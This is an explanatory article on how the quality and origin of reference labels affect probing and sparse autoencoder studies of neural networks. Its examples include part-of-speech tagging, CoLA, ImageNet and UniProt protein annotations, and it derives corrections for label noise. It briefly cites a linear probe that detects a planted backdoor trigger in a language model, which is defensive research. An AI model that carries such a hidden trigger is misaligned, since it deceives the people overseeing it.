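# Reference Labels in Probing: Where They Come From, How Good They Are, and When They Are Circular

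## What a probe is scored against

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds about its inputs. Each layer of a network turns an input, such as a sentence, a protein or an image, into a list of numbers called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun, whether part of a protein binds another molecule, or how far a pixel lies from the camera. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Researchers have since probed translation systems, speech recognisers, vision models and large language models.

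Every probe needs labels, both to train on and to be scored against. A person or program made those labels, usually with some mistakes. Critics of probing have mostly worried about the probe's size and its capacity to memorise. The labels have received less attention, and in 2021 Belinkov judged that nobody had properly studied the effect of the probing dataset.

### The recipe

The researcher runs the network on a collection of inputs, records the activations *h* at a chosen layer, and attaches a label to each input. The researcher then trains the probe on part of the collection, keeping the network frozen. Most probes are linear, with the form ŷ = g(W*h* + b). Training adjusts W and b, and g converts W*h* + b into probabilities for categories or leaves it unchanged for a quantity such as depth. The probe's score is how well its predictions match the labels on the inputs held out of training.

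Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data and the dataset that supplies the labels. Changing any of these can change the score, so a figure such as 87.8 (his example) is hard to interpret without a comparison. Some researchers compare it with the score of a probe on a randomised copy of the network, which is often surprisingly high. Others use the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, in which the probe has to learn random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, and low selectivity suggests that the probe has memorised its training set.

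A control task tests how well the probe can memorize, not whether the labels are correct. If a part-of-speech tagger consistently marks certain plural nouns as verbs, the probe may be able to learn that pattern from the activations, in which case selectivity stays high.

### Property, reference and prediction

Papers on probing often conflate three things, which we call T, R and P. T is the property itself, a fact about the input or the world. R is the reference, the set of labels that stands in for T. P is the probe's prediction. The score measures how well P matches R, but the claim people want to make is usually about P and T. For example, they might claim that "layer 6 encodes part of speech" when the experiment showed only that a linear classifier on layer 6 reproduces most of a particular tagger's output.

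Sometimes the difference doesn't matter, because R equals T. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network that had learned to play Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Their probes read from the network's activations which disc, if any, lay on each square. The rules of Othello determine the board after any sequence of moves, so a short program can compute every label. Few properties of sentences or proteins can be computed from rules in this way.

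Suppose a probe for whether a word is a noun agrees with the labels on 900 of 1,000 held-out words, for a score of 90%. If the labels are all correct, the probe's accuracy at identifying nouns is also 90%. But suppose an automatic tagger made the labels and got 100 of them wrong, mostly by marking plural nouns such as "waltzes" as verbs. The probe could then be right about all 1,000 words and still score 90%, because it would disagree with the tagger on the 100 words the tagger got wrong. It could also score 90% while being right about only 800 words, if it learned in training to repeat all 100 of the tagger's mistakes, which count as successes, and made 100 mistakes of its own on other words.

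The score alone does not distinguish these cases. If a yes-or-no reference label is wrong 10% of the time and a probe scores 90% against it, the probe's accuracy on the property itself can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Where it falls depends on whether the label errors are scattered or follow a pattern that a probe can learn, and on whether the labeller and the probed network make the same mistakes (the problem of circularity).

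### Where labels come from

The labels in this field come from four main sources. Specialists maintain curated databases of facts about genes or proteins, collected from the scientific literature. Expert annotators, such as linguists, read the inputs and label them by hand. Software derives labels from predicted three-dimensional protein structures, such as which parts of the chain touch. Other models also produce labels. A depth estimator can label each pixel of an image with its depth, a parser can label the grammar of a sentence, and a language model can label almost anything.

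A reader can judge reference labels only with a record of where they came from. For the noun labels, that record needs to include who or what produced them, when, and the version if it was a tagger. It also needs to include what information the producer had, since a tagger that receives only "waltzes" has to guess whether it is a noun, while one that receives the whole sentence has a fair chance of getting it right. The record should also show whether the labels apply to words, fragments of words or sentences, and how the researcher handled words that nobody labelled. A researcher can leave those words out of the score or count them as "not a noun", but counting them turns every gap in the reference into a negative label.

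### How to read the metrics

For a yes-or-no property, four counts describe the result. True positives are inputs that both the probe and the reference mark "yes", and true negatives those that both mark "no". A false positive is a "yes" from the probe where the reference has "no"; a false negative is the reverse. The usual metrics follow from these:

- Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which probe and reference agree.
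- Precision is true positives divided by everything that the probe marked "yes".
- Recall is true positives divided by everything that the reference marks "yes".
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only if both are high.
- The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) is for probes that output a graded value. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive input gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

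Accuracy is misleading when the property is rare. If one amino acid in a hundred belongs to a binding site, a probe that always outputs "no" is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero. AUROC does not require choosing a cut-off between "yes" and "no". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports an AUROC of over 99% for a simple linear detector of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. Researchers had planted the trigger, so they knew which inputs contained it.

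The word "true" in these names is misleading. A true positive is a case where the probe's prediction P and the reference label R are both positive, whatever the truth T is. Where the reference misses positive cases, some of the false positives will be correct predictions.

### Protein models and sparse autoencoder features

Many of the best-documented label problems come from biology. Biologists can write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain. A protein language model is a network trained on very large numbers of these strings to predict hidden letters from the rest. ESM-2, a widely used example, trains without any information about proteins' shapes or functions, yet probes can read structural properties from the activations of such models. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites recent evidence that these networks mostly store patterns of coevolution, meaning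 positions in the chain that tend to change together over evolutionary time, and have not learned the underlying physics. It also notes that ESMFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, takes ESM-2's activations as its input, so a shape from ESMFold is a poor independent check on ESM-2.

With a probe, the researcher picks a property and looks for it in the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require this choice at the start. It is a small network with an encoder that turns an activation vector into a much longer one whose entries are mostly zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero entries. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the entries, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Each entry is an SAE feature. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing, which single neurons in a network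 seldom do.

SAE features come without names, so researchers use labels to interpret them. Simon and Zou trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, expanding the 320 neurons of each layer into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the protein database UniProt. For each pair of feature and annotation, they tried five activation thresholds, treated every amino acid above the threshold as a predicted "yes" for the annotation, computed F1, and kept the best score. This is effectively a probe, with the on-or-off prediction from activations as P and the database label as R. Simon and Zou used the labels to select features but not to train them. They looked for strong pairs in 25,000 proteins and then confirmed them in another 25,000. The second set matters because, with thousands of candidate features for each annotation, some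 would match by luck.

By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched some annotation with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. After Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights, no features matched. This control shows that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned, but it does not test whether the annotations are right or complete. In at least one case, a "false positive" was on a motif that Swiss-Prot had not marked but that another database, InterPro, listed for the same protein.

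The unit used to count recall can decide the result on its own. One feature responds to only two positions in a family of protein regions that are hundreds of amino acids long. Every response falls inside a labelled region, so precision is perfect, but recall counted by amino acid is 0.011 and F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou count recall by region instead, because the feature finds every region in the test set. Recall and F1 then rise to 1.0, although the activations and the database are unchanged. The choice is defensible, but it means a feature can get a perfect score without showing where a region starts or ends.

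### Three claims

The weakest claim a good score supports is that the labels can be decoded from the activations. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes this precise. The mutual information between labels Z and activations *h* is I(Z; *h*) = H(Z) − H(Z | *h*), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Z | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions, cannot fall below H(Z | *h*), so a low loss guarantees that the mutual information is high. In practice Z is the reference label R, so the guarantee covers I(R; *h*). It holds even if every label is wrong, as long as the errors are systematic enough to predict.

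To claim that the model tracks the property, one also needs evidence about R and T, and evidence that P follows T even when T occurs without the features that usually accompany it. Correct labels don't provide the second kind of evidence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes meant to detect whether a language model's activations mark a statement as true. The probes did poorly on negated statements, even after training on the unnegated versions alongside other negated examples. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not elsewhere. *Representation in large language models* accepts this concern but points out that a successful probe still shows a correlation between activations and the property. That seems right, but it only supports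 the claim that the property can be decoded from the activations.

The most ambitious claim is that the model learned the property without being given it. The labels create a different problem for this claim, because they give the property to the probe. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) objects that a probe trained on explicit examples of a property may learn to construct it from surface patterns, so its success need not show that the model already had the knowledge. Randomised networks and control tasks help against this objection, but not if the answers were in the model's own training data, as they would be for a language model whose training text included dictionaries that list "waltz" as a noun. Ruling that out requires knowing what the model was trained on and where the labels came from.

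A good score under any of these headings does not show whether the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test for use, researchers alter the activations and observe how the output changes.

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding addresses both what activations contain and what the network does with them. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria: it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a given input. She draws these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as a starting point for a theory, without claiming that they are necessary and sufficient. She includes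 the third criterion because people use representations to explain failures as well as successes. It also distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. For example, activations that carry no information about part of speech cannot misrepresent a noun as a verb.

Her example is BERT, a language model, further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activation so that the outputs of part-of-speech probes move towards the true label, "noun", while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

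The test requires someone to know the true label. Harding assumes this, since every input in her framework comes with a "true label distribution", which makes R and T the same. An experimenter has only R. Suppose the tagger also mislabelled "waltzes" as a verb. The probe reads "verb" from BERT's activation, which matches the reference label and is scored as correct. Trying to correct the activation would push it towards "verb", where it already is, and BERT would still classify the sentence as ungrammatical. The researcher would then reject the right explanation. If the activation had been correct and the probe had read "noun", the probe's output would have been scored as an error, although BERT had made none.

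*Use and usability* (2026) argues that the line between representation and misrepresentation can be indefinite, because systems put old representations to new uses. Its example from the brain is the visual word form area, where activity that may have evolved to represent faces and objects now carries content about text. The same could hold for BERT. If later layers use an activation to sort words by a property close to, but not the same as, part of speech, comparing the activation with flawless noun labels will still show errors, but those errors will concern a property that the network was not representing.

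## How independent label errors change a probe's score

Label errors are easiest to correct for when they are unrelated to the probe's errors, such as those from an annotator occasionally clicking the wrong button. The network's activations don't predict where these mistakes occur, so their effect on the probe's measured accuracy depends only on how common they are.

Take a yes-or-no property. Let *a* be the probe's true accuracy, meaning the share of inputs on which its prediction matches the property itself, and let *e* be the share of reference labels that are wrong. Probe and reference agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the measured accuracy *m* is

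m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A probe that is right 95% of the time, scored against labels that are wrong 5% of the time, gets 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Half of its apparent mistakes are really mistakes in the labels. Solving for *a* gives the correction:

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

which turns 0.905 back into 0.95. A perfect probe (a = 1) scores 1 − e, so the label error rate sets a ceiling on the score. In the earlier example of noun labels that were 10% wrong, a score of 90% was compatible with any true accuracy from 80% to 100%. If the errors are independent, only 100% fits. A score of 93% against the same labels would imply a true accuracy of 104%, which means that the estimate of *e* is too high, the test set is too small, or the probe has learned some of the reference's mistakes.

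Independence between label errors and probe errors is a strong assumption. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, point out that human annotators can be expected to make more errors on intrinsically hard inputs. Probes often fail on hard inputs too. When the probe and the labels are wrong on the same inputs more often than they would be by chance, they agree more often, and the correction above overstates the probe's accuracy.

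### Smaller differences

Most conclusions from probing rest on comparisons between layers or models. Subtracting one half from both sides of the first formula gives m − ½ = (1 − 2e)(a − ½), so label noise moves every score towards chance and multiplies every difference between scores by 1 − 2e. If two layers have true accuracies of 90% and 94%, a 10% label error rate reduces the gap from 4 points to 3.2, and a 25% error rate reduces it to 2. The gap between a trained network and a randomised copy shrinks by the same factor. Selectivity falls because noise lowers the score on the real task but not on the control task, whose random labels have no right answer to deviate from. In the 95% example, selectivity falls by 4.5 points.

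A smaller gap takes more test data to detect. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives how many noisy test samples are worth one perfectly labelled sample, and finds that the number can be surprisingly low at realistic error rates. The sampling variance of the corrected estimate, divided by that of an estimate from the same number of clean labels, is m(1 − m) / [(1 − 2e)² a(1 − a)], where m is measured accuracy, a is true accuracy and e is the label error rate. For a probe with 95% true accuracy, one clean label is worth about 2.2 noisy ones when 5% of labels are wrong, and about 10 when 20% are. Extra labels of the same quality make the estimate more precise but don't raise the ceiling on the measured score.

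With more than two categories, the probe and the reference can both be wrong and still disagree. If label errors are spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong categories, the second term of the formula becomes (1 − a)e/(k − 1). The highest possible score is still 1 − e, but differences between scores shrink less than with two categories. With 5% label errors, a difference keeps about 95% of its size for 17 parts of speech, compared with 90% for a yes-or-no property.

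### Estimating the ceiling

Applying any of this requires a value for *e*. The best-known survey of label errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that looked suspicious given a trained model's predicted probabilities. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example sent for review, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them accepted it. About half of the flagged labels were errors by this test, which implied an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's sketches.

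These are lower bounds, because the workers saw only what the algorithm had flagged. When experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they rejected 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole validation set from 6% to nearly 20%. In more than half of the rejected cases, however, the experts thought that both the original label and the suggested alternative applied. Whether such a label is an error depends on whether the property has one right answer per image.

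A recent example shows how to estimate a ceiling from a small sample of checked labels. Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, trained classifiers to detect whether a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished a turn or only paused. An audio language model supplied the labels. A listener's verdicts on 197 clips put their accuracy at 99.3% where two sources of evidence about a clip agreed, and 93.5% where they conflicted. Weighting these figures by each group's share of the test set gives the ceiling:

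0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% ≈ 97.1%

The best classifier scored 86.13%, so label errors were not its main limitation. If the errors were independent with e = 0.029, its true accuracy would be about 88.4%. The classifier is a network trained end to end, but the same calculation applies to a probe on a frozen network.

The ceiling is uncertain. Even if the 197 clips were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about two points either way. Santhoshkumar also used these clips to choose the labelling model from seven candidates, which tends to overstate the chosen model's accuracy. On three clips, all seven models contradicted the listener, and a second listening confirmed the models' labels. Nobody reports a similar re-check of clips where the listener and models agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have remained.

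### Rare properties

When a property is rare, label errors that barely change a probe's accuracy can greatly distort its other metrics. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 amino acids belong to binding sites, and that the reference labels all 100 correctly but also labels 1% of the other 9,900 as positive. It then has 199 positive labels, 99 of them false. A perfect probe finds only the 100 real ones, so its measured recall is 100/199, or about 0.50. Its measured precision is still 1 and its measured accuracy is about 99%. A reader who saw only the recall would conclude that the probe misses half of the amino acids in binding sites.

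If a reference misses no true positives but wrongly labels a share ρ of the true negatives as positive, a perfect probe's measured recall is π / (π + (1 − π)ρ), where π is the property's prevalence. The following table gives the probe's scores when ρ is 1%.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 99.1% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
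| 1% | 99.0% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

This matters for studies that accept a match above a fixed cut-off, as Simon and Zou did with an F1 of 0.5 for SAE features. If F1 is counted by amino acid and the prevalence is 1%, a reference that wrongly marks just over 2% of the negatives as positive would lower a perfect feature's F1 to 0.5. Leaving true sites unmarked lowers precision instead of recall. If a reference omits 1% of the sites, a perfect probe's precision falls by only 1%, although databases can omit far more than that.

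### Area under the curve

The AUC depends on how often the probe ranks a positive input above a negative one, and with noisy labels some of the "positives" are really negatives. Let α be the share of labelled positives that are truly negative, and β the share of labelled negatives that are truly positive. Drawing one input from each labelled group gives four possibilities:

- With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are right, and the probe orders the pair correctly with probability AUC.
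- With probability αβ, both labels are wrong, so the reference has the pair backwards and the probability of agreement is 1 − AUC.
- With probability (1 − α)β, both inputs are truly positive, and which one gets the higher value is a coin toss.
- With probability α(1 − β), both are truly negative, and the order is again a coin toss.

Adding these up gives the result that Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove in general form:

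measured AUC − ½ = (1 − α − β)(true AUC − ½)

In the binding-site example, α is 99/199 and β is 0, so a perfect probe has a measured AUC of about 0.75. The AUC is this low because α depends on prevalence. When negatives far outnumber positives, mislabelling a small share of the negatives can make half of the labelled positives wrong.

Label errors don't change the ranking of probes by AUC if the chance of an error depends only on the true class. The same linear formula then converts every true AUC to its value on noisy labels, so the layer with the highest AUC on noisy labels also has the highest on clean ones, apart from sampling luck. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates, behaves the same way, and give strong evidence that almost no other classification measure does.

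F1 lacks this protection. Suppose one probe in the binding-site example finds 70 of the 100 sites with no false alarms, for a true F1 of 0.82. A second finds all 100 but adds 50 false alarms, for a true F1 of 0.80. Against the noisy reference, the first scores about 0.52 and the second about 0.58. The 99 false labels add positives that neither probe can find except by luck, so each extra false alarm lowers F1 by relatively less, and the second probe scores higher despite its false alarms.

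If α and β are known, a researcher can solve two linear equations for the probe's false positive and false negative rates against the true labels. In general, the noisy labels do not determine α and β without further assumptions. A researcher can estimate them directly by checking a sample of both labelled positives and labelled negatives by hand.

Even with perfect labels, the best possible AUC may be below 1, because the activations may not contain enough information to determine the label. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proposes estimators for the best balanced error and AUC that any classifier could reach. The estimators use soft labels, which give a probability instead of a yes or no, and can correct for simple kinds of corruption in those labels. They do not correct for errors that vary arbitrarily from input to input, as an automatic labeller's errors often do.

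### Quantities such as depth

For a continuous property, the simplest model of the reference is R = T + E, where T is the true value and the error E averages zero and is unrelated to both T and the probe's prediction P. The error then adds nothing to the covariance between P and R, but it does increase the spread of R. Dividing the same covariance by a larger spread gives

corr(P, R) = corr(P, T) × √reliability

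where reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of R. If the errors in a set of depth labels have half the standard deviation of the true depths, reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A perfect probe then reaches a correlation of only 0.89, and a probe whose true correlation is 0.90 measures about 0.80. R², the share of variance explained, falls by the full factor of 0.8 if the study computes it as the squared correlation.

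The variance of E adds to every probe's mean squared error, so absolute differences between layers stay the same. But the added constant moves the ratio between two layers' measured errors closer to one, so a claim that one layer has "half the error" of another can be badly off.

### Errors in training labels

The formulas so far concern the labels used for scoring. Errors in the labels used for training often do much less harm, because a linear probe sets each weight from many examples and random errors don't shift the weights in any consistent direction. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, then among inputs whose activations clearly indicate a noun, about 90% still carry the label "noun". A probe that learns the majority label can therefore score close to 100% on clean labels, but only about 90% on labels as noisy as its training set.

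In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz report that labels from user feedback or outside adjudicators had higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source. They therefore accept naturally occurring errors in training data but regard them as a problem in the labels used for evaluation. If a filter with 1% true error and another with 2% are both scored against labels with a 5% error rate, their measured error rates are 5.9% and 6.8%, so the second filter appears to make only about 15% more errors when it actually makes twice as many.

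The condition for averaging to work is fairly mild. Let η be the probability that the true answer is "yes" for inputs with a given pattern of activations, and *f* the probability that the labeller flips the answer for those inputs. The share labelled "yes" is (1 − f)η + f(1 − η), which rearranges to

share labelled "yes" − ½ = (1 − 2f)(η − ½)

As long as the flip rate *f* is below one half, the majority label is the right one. Menon and colleagues prove that the best classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best for the clean ones, even if *f* varies between inputs, provided that it stays below one half everywhere and does not depend on the true answer. They also prove that a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most its excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2*f*, where *f* is the highest flip rate for any input. Dividing by 1 − 2*f* multiplies the excess error by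 1.25 when the maximum flip rate is 10% and by 5 when it is 40%, so heavy noise calls for much more training data.

The proof assumes a classifier flexible enough to fit the best solution, which a linear probe may not be. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that standard methods for training linear classifiers, including logistic regression, can do no better than guessing even when every label has the same chance of being flipped. This is a worst case, but it means researchers cannot assume that a linear probe is robust to such errors.

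Unequal flip rates cause a milder problem. If annotators miss 40% of the true positives but never label a negative as positive, inputs that are certainly positive are labeled positive only 60% of the time. A probe with the usual cut-off of 0.5 will then predict positive only where η is above 0.83. The probe still ranks inputs in the same order, so its AUC doesn't change, and lowering the cut-off to 0.3 restores its accuracy.

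Label errors don't average out when most of the labels are wrong for a group of inputs that the activations distinguish. This happens with the tagger that marks plural nouns as verbs, and more training data from it reinforces the mistake. If the activations carried no information about what triggers the tagger's errors, the same errors would act as random noise. Whether label noise is systematic therefore depends on the network as well as the labeller.

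Santhoshkumar found labels of this kind in an early version of the Tamil dataset. A rule had marked a speaker as unfinished whenever a pause fell inside a single transcript segment. On those clips, the rule agreed with the human listener only 44.4% of the time. Segment boundaries reflected how the transcriber had divided the text, and many speakers had finished one sentence before the pause and started another after it. Labelling more clips with the same rule could not have fixed the problem, so the language model relabelled the whole set, which changed the label on 53% of the clips the rule had marked as unfinished.

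When the test labels come from the same flawed process as the training labels, a model that has learned the errors is scored as correct for reproducing them, so its score can exceed 1 − e. Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 image classifiers. Correcting the ImageNet test labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged. But when they ranked the models only on the images whose labels reviewers had corrected, NASNet, a large network, fell from first with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce more of the systematic errors, but they do not establish why.

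The selection of images may explain part of the reversal. Predictions from a related network, ResNet-50, flagged suspicious ImageNet labels, and an image entered this group only if reviewers preferred the suggested label to the original. This gives networks similar to ResNet-50 an advantage on the corrected labels, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

### Label noise in language-model probes

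In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on noisy labels in probing. They tested whether SAE features make better probe inputs than raw activations. If each feature stands for one recognisable concept, a probe built on features might be less easily misled by wrong labels.

They assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets, on subjects ranging from logical entailment to whether a headline had made the front page, and recorded the language model Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text. They then flipped a random fraction of the training labels, from 0 to 50% in steps of five percentage points. They also corrupted the validation labels, which were used to tune each probe's settings, but not the test labels. At each noise level they compared logistic regression on the raw activations with logistic regression on the 128 SAE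 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Elsewhere in the study they chose among several probing methods by validation score. Corrupted validation labels would have made that choice unreliable here, so they fixed one method for raw activations and one for SAE features in advance.

Averaged over the datasets, the SAE probe showed no meaningful improvement in AUC at any noise level, though it did better on some individual datasets. The overall result was the same for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The test labels had no added noise, so the experiment measures the effect of errors in the training labels, not how errors in the test labels limit a probe's maximum score. The top noise level is uninformative because flipping half of all yes-or-no labels at random leaves nothing to learn. A plain linear probe already averages out random flips fairly well, so SAE features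 might still have an advantage when the errors are systematic.

The test labels also contained more errors than the design assumed. One dataset, CoLA, is a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that was active on ungrammatical text and often conflicted with the labels. Many of the sentences where the two conflicted, such as "He will can go", were plainly ungrammatical but labelled acceptable. Ordinary logistic regression also identified this kind of error, so an SAE was not needed to find them.

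To estimate how common label errors were, the researchers had three large language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences and took the majority vote as correct. By that standard, 25% of the labels were wrong. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement. If the property is yes-or-no and errors are independent, a probe that is always right would score 75% at the first error rate and 87% at the second. Differences between probes would shrink to 50% and 74% of their true size.

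They then trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. Logistic regression, the 128-feature probe and the single feature were all about as accurate as the original labels. On the sentences where the CoLA labels differed from the vote, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst. This fits the idea that more flexible probes absorb more of the labels' systematic errors, although it is only one dataset.

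The majority vote is sometimes wrong too. It rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", a normal English construction with the verb phrase moved to the front. The formula for a probe's score also works with the vote in place of the probe. If the vote is wrong on 10% of sentences and its errors are independent of CoLA's, a disagreement rate of 25% implies that about 19% of the CoLA labels are wrong.

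## Labels from curated databases

Protein databases lack labels for many true facts because nobody has studied the proteins closely enough to record them. In CoLA, by contrast, every sentence has a label, even if some are wrong. Researchers who score a probe against a protein database usually count a missing label as a "no", which can change the score more than the database's mistakes do.

The standard source of protein labels is UniProtKB, the main database of the UniProt consortium. Expert curators review every entry in its smaller part, Swiss-Prot. Software annotates the entries in the much larger part, TrEMBL, without individual review.

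### How a protein gets its labels

Curators read papers about a protein and record the findings in its entry, as text and as terms from fixed vocabularies. *UniProt* (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked for BLVRB, an enzyme known for helping to break down haem in the fetal liver. A new paper showed that BLVRB also attaches a chemical group to cysteines (an amino acid) on certain other proteins, including the insulin receptor. Curators added the reaction to BLVRB's entry and marked the modified cysteines in the entries of three target proteins. Marks like these tie a fact to a position in the protein chain, and probes of protein models use them as labels.

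Researchers have studied only a small share of proteins experimentally, so curators also annotate proteins by copying statements from similar ones. In an example from training slides by Expasy (2022), a Swiss bioinformatics portal, curators copy the annotation of a well-characterised human protein to its unstudied mouse counterpart.

Other labels come from rules. PROSITE, a database of protein families and domains (sections of a protein that form a unit), describes many of them with profiles, statistical summaries of the amino acids found at each position. When a protein matches a profile, a linked rule supplies lines for its Swiss-Prot entry, including the domain's name and boundaries, its active sites and its disulfide bonds, which link pairs of cysteines. A sample rule in PROSITE's *User Manual for the Web View* places a disulfide bond between positions 60 and 80 if both are cysteines,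 and marks the label "By similarity". Such a label means that two cysteines sit where related proteins have a bond, even if nobody has observed the bond in this protein.

UniProt attaches evidence codes to its statements so that readers can tell these cases apart. The codes come from a shared vocabulary of several hundred terms, most of them for experimental or computational evidence. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains that readers can use this evidence to trace a statement back to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm.

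A separate code records how sure UniProt is that the protein exists. In release 2026_04, UniProt (2026) counts 576,073 Swiss-Prot entries, of which 21.2% have evidence from the protein itself and 9.4% have evidence only from its RNA transcript. Most of the others are inferred from related proteins, which made up 67.3% of entries in the release statistics of UniProt (2025). These figures don't measure the share of labels that rest on experiments, because a laboratory may have detected a protein whose binding-site labels all come from a rule. A researcher has to check the evidence code on each label.

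The Swiss-Prot fields that Simon and Zou list in *InterPLM* do not include evidence codes, so an active site found by experiment counted the same as one copied from a related protein. A stricter study could score only against experimental labels, but it would have to leave the copied labels out of the score, because many of them are correct and counting them as negatives would introduce errors.

### Wrong labels

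Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often databases give enzymes the wrong function. They chose 37 enzyme families with well-established chemistry and checked 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to those families. To pass, a sequence had to match the patterns of its family and of its superfamily, a wider group of related families that can catalyse different reactions. It also had to contain the amino acids needed for the reaction and score above a family-specific cut-off on a hidden Markov model, a kind of statistical profile.

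Swiss-Prot's error rate was close to zero for most families. In TrEMBL and the other two databases, the average error rate for a superfamily ranged from about 5% to 63%. Schnoes and colleagues found that 85% of the errors in one of them, GenBank NR, were overpredictions, meaning the label gave a more specific function than the evidence supported. Errors also seemed to spread by copying. One protein labelled "mandelate racemase" appeared to be a different enzyme, and 11 very similar sequences had the same label.

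A probe can learn label errors that follow sequence similarity, because a protein language model's activations also reflect similarity. If six of those twelve sequences were in the training set and six in the test set, a probe could learn the wrong label from the first six and be marked correct for repeating it on the other six.

The low error rate in Swiss-Prot is good evidence about labels for whole enzymes in well-studied families. The check relied on sequence models, so it could have made the same mistakes as the annotators. But when later experiments characterised 27 of the sequences, the results matched the check for 26. Swiss-Prot did contain some errors, including a soybean protein labelled as glyoxalase I that experiments had shown to be a glutathione transferase.

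Labels for less studied enzymes may be less accurate. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) reports laboratory tests of 122 proteins from a single enzyme class. These tests, combined with sequence similarity and predicted domains, indicate that at least 78% of the sequences in the class might have the wrong label. This figure applies only to that class and is not an error rate for Swiss-Prot.

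Schnoes and colleagues asked only whether existing labels were correct. A database could pass that test perfectly while omitting most of the true labels.

### Uneven attention

Swiss-Prot covers only a small fraction of known proteins. UniProt recently removed tens of millions of redundant or less well-supported entries from TrEMBL, and Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, count about 141 million entries that UniProt planned to keep. These include all of Swiss-Prot, which makes up only about 0.4% of the total.

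The 0.4% is also a biased sample. Expasy notes that published experiments concentrate on a limited number of model organisms, and Schnoes and colleagues point out that Swiss-Prot overrepresents the proteins that scientists know most about. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder describe how this bias can reinforce itself because annotation pipelines depend on similarity to known families. Well-studied families gain more labels, while unfamiliar proteins remain hard to classify.

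Bateman and colleagues report that about 17% of curated proteins have metal-binding sites marked, compared with 3% of unreviewed ones. If proteins in the two groups bind metals equally often, and the curated labels are complete, then fewer than one in five of the unreviewed proteins that bind metals have those sites marked.

UniProt increasingly fills such gaps with learned models. Its UniRule system applies rules that curators write, using protein families from InterPro, a resource that combines family and domain profiles from many databases. A second system, ARBA, learns rules from existing annotation. When UniProt added a new set of family profiles to ARBA, ARBA generated 9,141 rules and almost 120 million predictions.

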